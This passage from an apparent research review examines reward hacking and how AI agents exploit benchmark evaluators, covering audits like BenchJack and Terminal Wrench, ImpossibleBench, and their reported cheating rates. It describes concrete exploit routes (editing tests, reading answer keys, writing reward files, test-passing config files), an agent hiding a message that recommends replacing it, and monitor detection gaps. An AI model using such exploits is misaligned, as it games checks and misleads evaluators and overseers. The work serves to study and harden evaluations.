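The 2019 paper also has the closest formal counterpart to the claim that exploitation needs both an opening and skill. Under its definition, an agent has an instrumental goal (a means to reward) to cause an event if the agent can cause it and the event increases the observed reward. The paper shows possible causes and effects as a diagram with arrows. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's actions through the reward function to the reward, tampering with that function can't be an instrumental goal. If a path exists, tampering may still be useless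 or beyond the agent's ability. The paper expects such a path to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use it.

Skalse and colleagues call the line between tampering and exploiting a bad reward "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if its effects were visible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise separates flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments and calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". The distinction is still useful because the two problems need different repairs. A bad reward, such as the one that rewards the robot only for the attic, usually needs a better measure, and sealing off the grader would not fix it. A poorly constrained environment needs a bug fix or a new restriction.

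### Early evidence on capability thresholds

Theory shows when a reversal is possible but not how capable an agent must be to reach it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early attempt to measure this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulated settings (road traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and a video game) using nine flawed proxies. They kept each proxy fixed and varied what they call optimisation power, the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They did this mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

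In one traffic task, the true aim was short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a slip road, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars from merging, which left a few cars stuck on the slip road but raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway kept moving. The behaviour changed abruptly as network size increased, which the paper calls a phase transition.

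The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and four of those had a phase transition. In the video game, larger networks mostly flew better and scored well on both the proxy and the true reward, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start. Greater ability therefore led to exploitation only where the proxy rewarded it.

These were small networks, each trained for one task, so their thresholds are weak evidence of where a language model's would be. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models on coding tasks with a flawed evaluator. The hacking rate was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. In that environment, models exploited the evaluator only when they could also predict what it would accept.

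### An illustrative formula

A simple formula can show how openings, skill and propensity combine. It is an illustration constructed here, not an established model:

measured score = p + (1 − p) × e × k × w

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of tasks that the model solves honestly | 0.50 |
| e | Share of the unsolved tasks with an open route to the score | 0.30 |
| k | Chance that the model can find and carry out the route | 0.60 |
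| w | Chance that it takes the route when it can | 0.50 |

When it works honestly, the model fails half of the tasks. It gets a false pass on 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 9% of those, which raises its score by 0.045, from 0.50 to 0.545. If e, k or w is zero, the score stays at 0.50.

Very different models can get the same score, so the score alone isn't enough to identify the cause. If open routes exist on 90% of the unsolved tasks but the model can use them only 20% of the time, the score is also 0.545. A model that never cheats and solves 54.5% of the tasks gets the same score.

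The same 9% rate distorts the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. A model that honestly solves 10% of the tasks would score 0.181, and nearly half of its passes would be false. At 90%, the score would be 0.909, with about 1% of passes false. In practice, the weak model would probably have a lower k, which would narrow the difference.

Evaluators need different kinds of evidence to estimate the terms. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state what opportunity the model had to inspect tests or scoring code, which is evidence about e. *BenchShield* (2026) finds that a benchmark's files can reveal such opportunities before any agent runs. It also finds that a benchmark's ordinary records almost never show whether an attempt affected the reward, so evaluators need to monitor the run as well.

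Other researchers divide misbehaviour in comparable ways. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses motive, capability and the ability to evade monitoring. None of these corresponds directly to e, so the framework would not distinguish a sealed environment from an open one unless the difference affected one of those factors. *AM-Bench* (2026) includes opportunity, but calls it "perceived opportunity". Perception helps explain attempts, but the score depends on openings that exist. An agent that wrongly believes in an opening, as METR's did, can have a high w and make many attempts without raising its score.

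### What counts as access

The claim that exploitation requires access is almost true by definition if access includes any influence on the verdict. Every submission influences the verdict, so even an agent that passes by handing in a wrong answer has access in this sense. No experiment could produce a counterexample, because an agent with no influence on the verdict could not do the task either.

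If access means reaching the answers or the grading code, the claim that exploitation requires access is informative but false. GPT-4o passed a CVE-Bench task by flooding a server with random data, without reaching either. The traffic agents never touched the calculation of average speed. An agent can pass weak tests through ordinary work on the task, even if the grader is kept completely secret.

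The claim that exploitation needs an opening is more useful when it distinguishes two kinds of opening. One is a gap in what the score measures, which an agent can exploit through its normal submission. The other is a path to something the designer meant to keep from the agent, such as hidden data or the scoring code. Exploitation requires at least one of these. Copying a hidden answer requires a path to that answer, and altering the grader requires a path to the grader. A designer can test these narrower claims by closing the path, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether that type of exploit stops.

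The broader claim remains hard to refute even in this form, because if false passes continue after a designer has closed every known route, someone can always suppose that another route exists. The claim is therefore better used as a guide to what to look for than as a discovery about models.

### Skill, luck and the choice to exploit

The skill needed to exploit an opening varies greatly from one opening to another. An agent needs little skill to submit a flag that someone has left in a configuration file, but far more to write GPU code that recovers the correct answer from memory, as Sakana's agent did. The value of k therefore depends on both the model and the opening, and the same model may have a k near 1 for one opening and near 0 for another.

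Some false passes need no skill at exploitation. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that writes a program to test other software for flaws. The agent's own program crashes because of a bug, but the agent blames the software it was testing. The grader checks only for a crash, so it awards a pass. The formula doesn't account for accidental passes like this one.

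Training can also make up for low skill. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of stumbling on a working exploit per attempt. It will probably not find one in a single test run, but in 500 independent attempts during training, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and RL then reinforces the exploit. A small model can therefore acquire an exploit that it would rarely find in testing. The model also does not need to understand what it is doing. Everitt and colleagues (2019) leave open whether tampering requires advanced causal reasoning and point out that competence often comes before comprehension.

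An agent with an opening and enough skill may still notice the route and not use it, or report it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* offers some evidence that skill and propensity can change separately. Its comparisons suggest that instruction training made models better at predicting the flawed evaluator, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking. A low rate of exploitation could therefore come from inability or restraint. If it comes from restraint, a new prompt might weaken it without changing what the model can do.

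### When skill creates the opening

The formula treats e as fixed by the routes open before the agent starts, but a skilled agent may be able to open new ones. Suppose a better model raises k from 0.60 to 0.90 while p and w stay at 0.50. If e stays at 0.30, the score rises from 0.545 to 0.5675. If the model can also break through some of the barriers and e doubles to 0.60, the score reaches 0.635. An evaluator who assumed a fixed e would predict only half of the inflation.

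This weakens the separation between opening and skill, because whether a route is open depends partly on the agent. A locked door, for example, is an opening for someone who can pick the lock. One solution is to define e by the routes available under the permissions the designer set, and to record any access the agent creates as a separate event. The attempt on AISI's evaluation infrastructure would belong in that record. A list of intended permissions isn't enough on its own, because a similar attempt could succeed against weaker defences.

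Wang and Huang conjecture that above some capability threshold, agents turn from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to damaging the evaluation itself, but they offer only a partial formal analysis. The idea is plausible because agents gain more from attacking the evaluation as they get better at it. A single threshold seems unlikely, though, because some evaluations are better protected than others, and a model could be able to defeat one long before another. In their work on tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents improve.

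Some researchers prefer to design agents that have nothing to gain from tampering. In one design, the agent judges every future plan by its current reward function, so replacing that function later brings no benefit. This assumes the agent plans with an explicit reward function. Language-model agents generally have no such function to consult while they work, so it isn't clear how a developer would apply the idea to them.

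### Security tests, where skill is the thing being measured

Skill and openings are most closely connected in tests of hacking ability, where Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that cheating and competence come from the same underlying capability. In their fictional example, BrokenBench, an agent must find flaws in programs inside isolated containers, and the answers are stored outside on the host machine. The agent finds that its container can reach the software that manages the containers, uses it to read the answers, and reports every flaw correctly without analysing any of the programs.

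In the formula, the skill that raises p also raises k. An evaluator can't remove the threat by testing a less skilled agent, because the evaluation is meant to measure that skill. The evaluator can only lower the agent's propensity to cheat or close the openings. Abdelnabi and colleagues call constraints on the agent's behaviour "inner protections" and barriers in the environment "outer protections". They say that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections, and that this is a mistake when the benchmark tests adversarial thinking. AISI found attempts to cheat on its hacking tasks, which supports their view.

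It is somewhat too strong to say that solving a security test and exploiting the test environment take the same skill. Finding a memory error in a program and finding a badly configured container take different knowledge, and an agent could be much better at one than the other. A capable agent can also stay within the scope of its task, as professional security testers do. But the skills overlap enough that evaluators should expect a model that improves on the test to also improve somewhat at exploiting the test environment.

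Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target. If the target is a thoroughly checked encryption library and the benchmark runs on an ordinary Linux system, escaping from the container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. The agent would then score highest by attacking the container instead of the library. This requirement becomes harder to meet as benchmarks adopt better-protected targets to keep up with better models.

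One way to check whether the barriers around protected data hold is to place random values, called canaries, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in the agent's work, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and the evaluator should distrust the score. Canaries won't expose a weak test, or an agent that reads protected data but leaves the canary out of its work.

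The evaluator can also instruct an agent to break the benchmark and give it a fixed budget, such as $10,000. If the agent fails, and other agents can solve the real tasks for less, then cheating is probably more expensive than solving the tasks. The test doesn't guarantee this, and its result applies only to the agent and budget tested, so a more capable or cheaper model would require a new trial.

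## Benchmark audits and experiments that change what the agent can reach

Researchers can also audit a benchmark by instructing an agent to break it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor called BenchJack and ran it on ten widely used agent benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. They recommend auditing a benchmark before running any model on it, because a monitor that reads transcripts can only catch a flaw after an agent has exploited it.

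### How BenchJack works

BenchJack gives a coding agent (Claude Code, in the published results) a procedure and some analysis tools. The agent first searches the benchmark's code for the scripts that launch an evaluation, the scoring functions, the task files and every point where a tested agent's output reaches the grader. It then checks the code for eight recurring flaws and records where each one occurs, how serious it is and which tasks it affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to score on as many tasks as possible.

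The exploit must start the benchmark through its official entry point and use a standard or minimal agent. It may rely only on information a model could observe during a run and on actions a model could take. These rules prevent BenchJack from editing the benchmark beforehand. But BenchJack has read the scoring code before it writes the exploit, and a model taking the test may not have. The model could be able to take the same actions without learning that they would work. The audit therefore provides evidence about e in the earlier formula, the share of tasks with an open route, but little evidence about k or w.

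Wang and colleagues derived the eight flaws from past incidents of reward hacking:

| Flaw | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Agent and evaluator share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container |
| Answers ship with the test | NetArena, a network-management benchmark, keeps 5,000 questions and answers in its public code repository |
| The evaluator runs the agent's input as code | AgentBench does this with some answers to database tasks |
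| The agent's answer can instruct a model acting as judge | WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, puts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
| Weak string matching | WebArena accepts some long answers merely because they contain the expected text |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, does not count a crash during scoring as a failure |
| The evaluator trusts output the agent could have written | FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, reads the reward from a file in a folder the agent can write to |
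| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one container control over the host's container software |

An agent can exploit several of these flaws through its submission alone. Hiding the grader would not fix weak string matching, for example. Other flaws remain after a designer has closed a similar route. SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, but it keeps other files that the submission adds, and its test software automatically loads one kind of configuration file. A short file of that kind can make almost every test count as passed.

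The paper turns the flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions: six on isolation, four on the handling of agent input, five on model judges, five on scoring, three on evaluation logic, five on permissions and two on adversarial testing. One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that returns empty responses, since any task that gives it points has a flaw. An earlier checklist, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), reported this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of conversations with tool use that counted empty responses as successes.

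### What a near-perfect exploit score means

The tenth benchmark, AgentBench, stayed below 90% because its tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover, although BenchJack passed all of its database tasks. Across the ten benchmarks, BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or every task. A benchmark can therefore have dozens of minor bugs that barely affect its scores, while a single flaw in the shared evaluation code exposes all its tasks. The flaws that most often enabled the main exploits were a shared environment and trust in output the agent could have written.

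The exploit scores are stronger evidence than the count of 219 flaws, because the scores come from running the exploits, while the count depends on a coding agent's judgement of what is a flaw and which flaws are distinct. Wang and colleagues designed BenchJack around scores because findings are harder to verify.

A 100% exploit score also doesn't make models' published scores worthless. The paper cites IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. About a quarter of its correct answers were fixes copied from the project history. This distortion is serious but much smaller than the maximum an exploit could achieve, and finding it required records of what the model had done.

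The Berkeley team behind BenchJack had already published an audit of eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent scored 100% on six of them, though elsewhere it gives one of those six scores as roughly 100%. The agent scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computing. The eight benchmarks overlap with the ten audited later, so adding them would count some twice. The later audit includes OSWorld but not GAIA, and its exploit passed at least 90% of OSWorld tasks. The increase is probably due to a better exploit, in which case the original 73% understated how exploitable OSWorld was.

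### What remained after patching

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch each benchmark. The original exploits scored almost nothing on the patched versions. But when BenchJack audited them, it found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the two benchmarks. If the agent's code and the evaluator run in the same process, a patch can block one kind of interference without separating the two.

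Three rounds of patching and re-auditing worked much better on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. But these four benchmarks had responded best to the first patch, so the other six might not improve as much. The auditor might also have missed exploits on the two benchmarks that reached zero. A patch could also lower the rate by making the grader reject correct solutions, so a designer would need to check that they still pass.

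### Terminal Wrench and flaws in single tasks

BenchJack's most effective exploits work across a whole benchmark. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in individual tasks. They instructed agents to find ways to pass the tests for 1,860 tasks from five public command-line benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 suspect tasks. The team confirmed 331 of these, or 17.8% of the original 1,860, after further trials, automated classification and manual spot checks.

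The share ranged from 12.9% to 24.0% across the five benchmarks. One of them, SETA, supplied 241 of the 331 tasks, so the overall figure largely describes SETA. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide for benchmark designers, summarises the audit as finding over 15% of tasks exploitable.

The two audits give very different figures for Terminal-Bench, though each examined a version with 89 tasks. BenchJack exploited nearly all of them through a weakness in their shared environment, whereas Terminal Wrench looked for exploits specific to each task and confirmed them in only 14. The figures are compatible because they count different kinds of weakness, and fixing one kind would leave the other in place. The maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), so the number of tasks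 with their own exploits may now be lower.

Most of the exploits in Terminal Wrench reached nothing protected. Of 3,632 successful exploit runs, 2,243 contained what the paper calls a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but has no real logic. Only 529 involved reading the tests' source or an answer key, and 428 involved replacing system programs or libraries. Another 322 altered shared state, and 236 manipulated timers, counters or scoring. A run can belong to several categories, so the last four together cover at most 42% of the exploits. Better isolation would therefore leave most of these exploits working, and the designers would need better tests to stop them.

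The agents did not always cheat, even though they were prompted to look for a way to. On the confirmed tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a legitimate solution in 1,027 of 2,462 runs (42%), whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163 (2%). These rates don't measure either model's propensity to cheat without the instruction. A legitimate solution also isn't clear evidence of restraint, because an agent may give up on finding an exploit and solve the task instead.

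The data set also supports Wang and colleagues' argument that evaluators should not rely on monitoring alone. Bercovich and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 monitor records of exploits and legitimate runs. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs, the monitor caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

Bercovich recommends running a "please hack" version of every task before release. He is less keen on limiting agents' permissions, which in his experience makes tasks hard in uninteresting ways. He prefers to give agents unrestricted access so that they don't waste time on permissions, but BenchJack's checklist advises against giving them administrator rights by default. The disagreement is partly about how much such limits hinder agents. An audit can't measure this, because it requires running agents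 on the same tasks with and without the limits.

### Protecting the evaluator, the data or both

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) ran such a comparison on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agent proposes edits to a workspace containing the training script, evaluation script and data. It can raise its score illegitimately by changing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read test data.

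In the fully changeable workspace, the agent can edit the scoring code, and its training script can read the test files. In the second condition, the harness protects the evaluator by computing the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code stored elsewhere. The agent can still edit the local copy, but its edits don't affect the score. In the third, the harness protects the data by denying the training script access to the test files. The fourth condition combines both protections.

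Atinafu and Cohen tested each condition with scripted attacks, which always try both routes, and with ordinary agents instructed only to improve the score. The agents used one of two models, TinyLlama or the larger Qwen. The success rates were the same for both:

| Condition | Scripted change to the evaluator | Scripted use of test data | Ordinary agents, either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing protected | 100% | 100% | 50% |
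| Evaluator protected | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data protected | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protected | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The design nearly guarantees the scripted results, but they are still a useful check. They confirm that each protection stops the exploit it targets and has no effect on the other exploit. The narrower claims about access called for this kind of test. The results also show that one protection alone can be useless against an attacker who tries both exploits.

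Ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so protecting it made no difference to them, while protecting the evaluator removed all the false scores. Their 50% rate of tampering may reflect how the agents were built more than any tendency of the models. The experiment used two designs of ordinary agent in equal numbers, so both models would show this rate if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. TinyLlama is also very small, so the experiment is better evidence about the protections than about how often frontier models would tamper.

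Protecting the evaluator increased the median running time of ordinary agents by about 25% to 31%. In control runs that made no edits, using both protections added only about 2%.

### Thirteen models on tasks with shortcuts

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests more capable models on longer tasks. It has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up software, and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, from preparing the data to checking the result on hidden cases. Every task can be solved honestly, but the workspace also contains shortcuts, such as metadata left beside the input files.

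In one log task, the agent had to find the records that matched certain conditions in a 50-megabyte file. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers in two calls. When Thaman hid that folder, o3 solved the task honestly, so in this case it had the skill and used the leaked answers because they were quicker.

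The table gives exploit rates for standard tasks and for harder variants. The success rates can include runs that used a shortcut.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
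| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

These models are now well behind the frontier, so the rates don't describe current systems. Small differences between the rates also deserve little weight. Thaman ran each model on ten six-step instances of each task family, so one flagged step would give a rate of about 1.7% for that family. The paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on data-pipeline tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that sample size. The gap between the models near zero and those above 6% is far too large for this problem to explain.

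The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training data, but R1-Zero's later training relied mainly on RL, while V3's relied mainly on imitating examples. RL is therefore a plausible cause of R1-Zero's higher rate, though Thaman cautions that other parts of their later training also differed.

On the hard variants, agents could use the same shortcuts as before, but a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate rose. The increases for models that started at zero are too small to be reliable individually, but the rise across all 13 models is more convincing evidence that exploitation can increase even when access stays the same.

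### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each task needs the output of the previous one. The grader recomputes these intermediate results, so it can detect made-up ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Thaman attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, agents can largely check their own work. The fifth is the first step graded on data the agent cannot see, so the agent has to submit without being able to check whether it has succeeded. If this explanation is right, hiding the test data may make agents more likely to fabricate answers, though it also makes fabricated answers easier to catch.

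The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the hidden check from that of chain length, because both change at the fifth step. Moving the hidden check to the second step would separate them. The jump also depends on few observations. Thaman ran five chains per model at each length, or 65 chains of each length across the 13 models, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to only about five chains.

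### Hardening and honest success

Thaman then compared the standard environment with a hardened one that made four changes. It randomised intermediate outputs, checked that the agent had completed each step, protected the paths and input formats used in grading, and gave the agent access to fewer files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. (The 6.5% baseline is higher than the simple average of the 13 standard rates, which is 4.6%, so the hardening comparison probably covers a different mix of tasks.)

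The headline 87.7% reduction in exploitation came from four changes made together, so it can't be credited to reduced access alone. Tested separately, protecting the grading cut exploitation by 41.5%. Limiting which files the agent could read cut it by 36.9%, which left most of the exploitation in place.

The steady success rate is good evidence that these restrictions did not make the tasks much harder, which was Bercovich's worry. It is weaker evidence that models that would have cheated solved the tasks legitimately instead. Some did, including o3 on the log task. But many exploits in this benchmark involve inventing results, which the hidden checks reject. Those runs would fail in the standard environment too, so preventing the exploit would not lower the success rate even if the model still failed.

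### Blocking answers on the web

Agents that search the web can find answers outside the sandbox, which can inflate their scores. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI checked whether three Perplexity search agents had retrieved copies of test questions and answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, each agent did so for about 3.4% of the questions it completed. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

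When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15%, counting only the questions for which an agent had originally retrieved a copy from the site. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a fall in percentage points or a relative fall. A 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* would lower the overall score by about half a point.

Han and colleagues compared each agent's accuracy on the same questions with the site available and with it blocked. This is still a good test of whether the copies helped. Comparing questions that had leaked answers with other questions would be misleading if the leaked ones were easier to begin with.

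Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on the full *Humanity's Last Exam* and SimpleQA only modestly. Turning off search altogether lowered scores far more. Perplexity's most thorough agent scored roughly three times as high on *Humanity's Last Exam* with search as without it. Some of that gain may have come from leaked answers on other sites, but search also finds papers and reference works that a researcher could legitimately use, so the drop in score without search is not a measure of cheating.

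A narrower restriction allowed only pages published before the benchmark's release. Scores on the same two sets were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those with no search. This restriction should exclude copies of the benchmark made after its release while keeping older sources, which makes it a better control than switching search off. However, it depends on publication dates, which some pages lack, and it would not exclude older pages from which a question's author had taken the material.

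Han and colleagues also tried search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. They suspect that some of the search tools could not read the site's data previews. If so, the answers were public, but only some of the agents could reach them.

The balance between leaked answers and legitimate help can vary widely, as tests on medical questions show. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without web search. They estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. They compared different groups of questions and assumed the groups were equally difficult, so their estimate is less reliable than Scale AI's test, which compared results on the same questions.

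Their counts are informative even without that assumption. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, search raised accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%, and the agent retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, so leaks could account for much of the improvement. On the harder MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by about 12 points, from 28.5% to 40.6%, but the detector found leaked answers for only 23 of 2,450 questions. Even if all 23 had turned a wrong answer into a right one, they would explain less than one point of the gain. The detector can miss leaks, but leaked answers could explain the whole gain only if it missed more than nine in ten of them.

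## Comparing models given the same chance to cheat

The protection experiments varied each model's access. To find out whether more capable models exploit more, researchers have to compare different models with the same access. Thaman's results suggest that the relationship isn't simple, because the two most successful models on that benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, had very different exploit rates.

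Most comparisons that give models the same chance to cheat use one of two designs. In the first, the impossible task, the tests contradict the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so a pass is evidence of cheating. In the second, researchers plant a shortcut in the environment, such as an answer file, and record whether the agent uses it.

In the earlier formula, an impossible task sets p (honest success) to zero and e (the share of tasks with an open route) to one. The pass rate is then k × w, where k is the chance that the model can carry out a cheat and w is the chance that it takes it. With a planted shortcut, p can usually still vary, so a model may ignore the shortcut because it can do the task without it.

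### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a language model to alter the tests of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench (a collection of programming-contest problems). In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 5 where the correct answer is 4. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a new one demands a different result for the same input. The team kept a SWE-bench task only if its new tests rejected both the official repair and the unrepaired code, which left 349 tasks. The benchmark also has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, and every task comes in both versions.

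Agents could read the tests and, on SWE-bench, edit them. They could submit several times and received feedback on failures. They were told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The gap between this and its SWE-bench result may come partly from the tools, since the SWE-bench agents had a command line and a text editor, whereas the LiveCodeBench agents could only submit code. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to identical calls.

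Zhong and colleagues found that the more capable of the eight models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Because the pass rate is k × w, greater skill alone could produce the general trend. Consistent with this explanation, models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier. Even an agent that cheats has to understand the code first, which takes longer in a complicated project.

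The effects of instructions are better evidence about propensity, because changing the wording doesn't change the model's skill. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. But the loosest wording asked agents both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the tests took priority. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where loosening it raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

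Letting agents end the run by requesting human help also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered honest performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, though an agent could still write code that special-cased a test. When the tests were hidden, the few passes on impossible tasks seemed to come mostly from solutions general enough to handle an unexpected test. A pass on an impossible task is therefore very strong evidence of cheating, but it doesn't quite prove it.

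### Exploits that need little skill

Differences in skill matter less when almost any model can carry out an exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings on this principle. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can log an invalid sale. In another, a data-entry agent finds one task file empty and can invent an answer that passes a format check. A customer-service agent can offer its rating link less often to angry customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. Two settings use coding problems with one incorrect test, and two use multiple-choice questions that reward a wrong or harmful answer.

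All the frontier models exploited at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. This difference is better evidence about propensity than the differences in *ImpossibleBench*, because the exploits here are so easy. However, the customer-service and email scores are biased upward. Each is the difference between two rates, with negative differences counted as zero, so chance variation can produce a positive score when there is no effect.

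The suite also varied how long each model could reason. Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem that models from different companies differ in much more than capability. Every model exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation, and Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning. More reasoning may help a model find a loophole, but it may also lead the model to reconsider using one. RL reasoning training had a clearer effect, raising exploitation rates by 32% to 170% in relative terms across four pairs of models.

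### Shortcuts in games and data

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds shortcuts to 21 text games. The agent plays the game but can also explore a mock file system. In single-player games, the file system may contain a hidden solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, it contains the opponent's instructions and a file that the agent can edit to insert text into the opponent's input. Software records any use of these shortcuts, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

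Each of twelve models played five runs of three consecutive games in every environment. A run counted as a hack if the model exploited at least one of its three games. The win rate covers only games in which the model did not hack. Both figures are averages over the four types of opening:

| Model | Runs with a hack | Win rate without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.0% | 39.6% |
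| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| o3 | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 28.5% | 50.7% |

The table gives little evidence that better players hack more. The correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3, and it nearly disappears without Gemma, the weakest player. The win rate is an imperfect measure of how well a model plays without cheating, because it leaves out the games the model hacked, which may have been the harder ones.

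The averages also don't show the large differences between openings. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but a hidden solution in only 10%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of runs.

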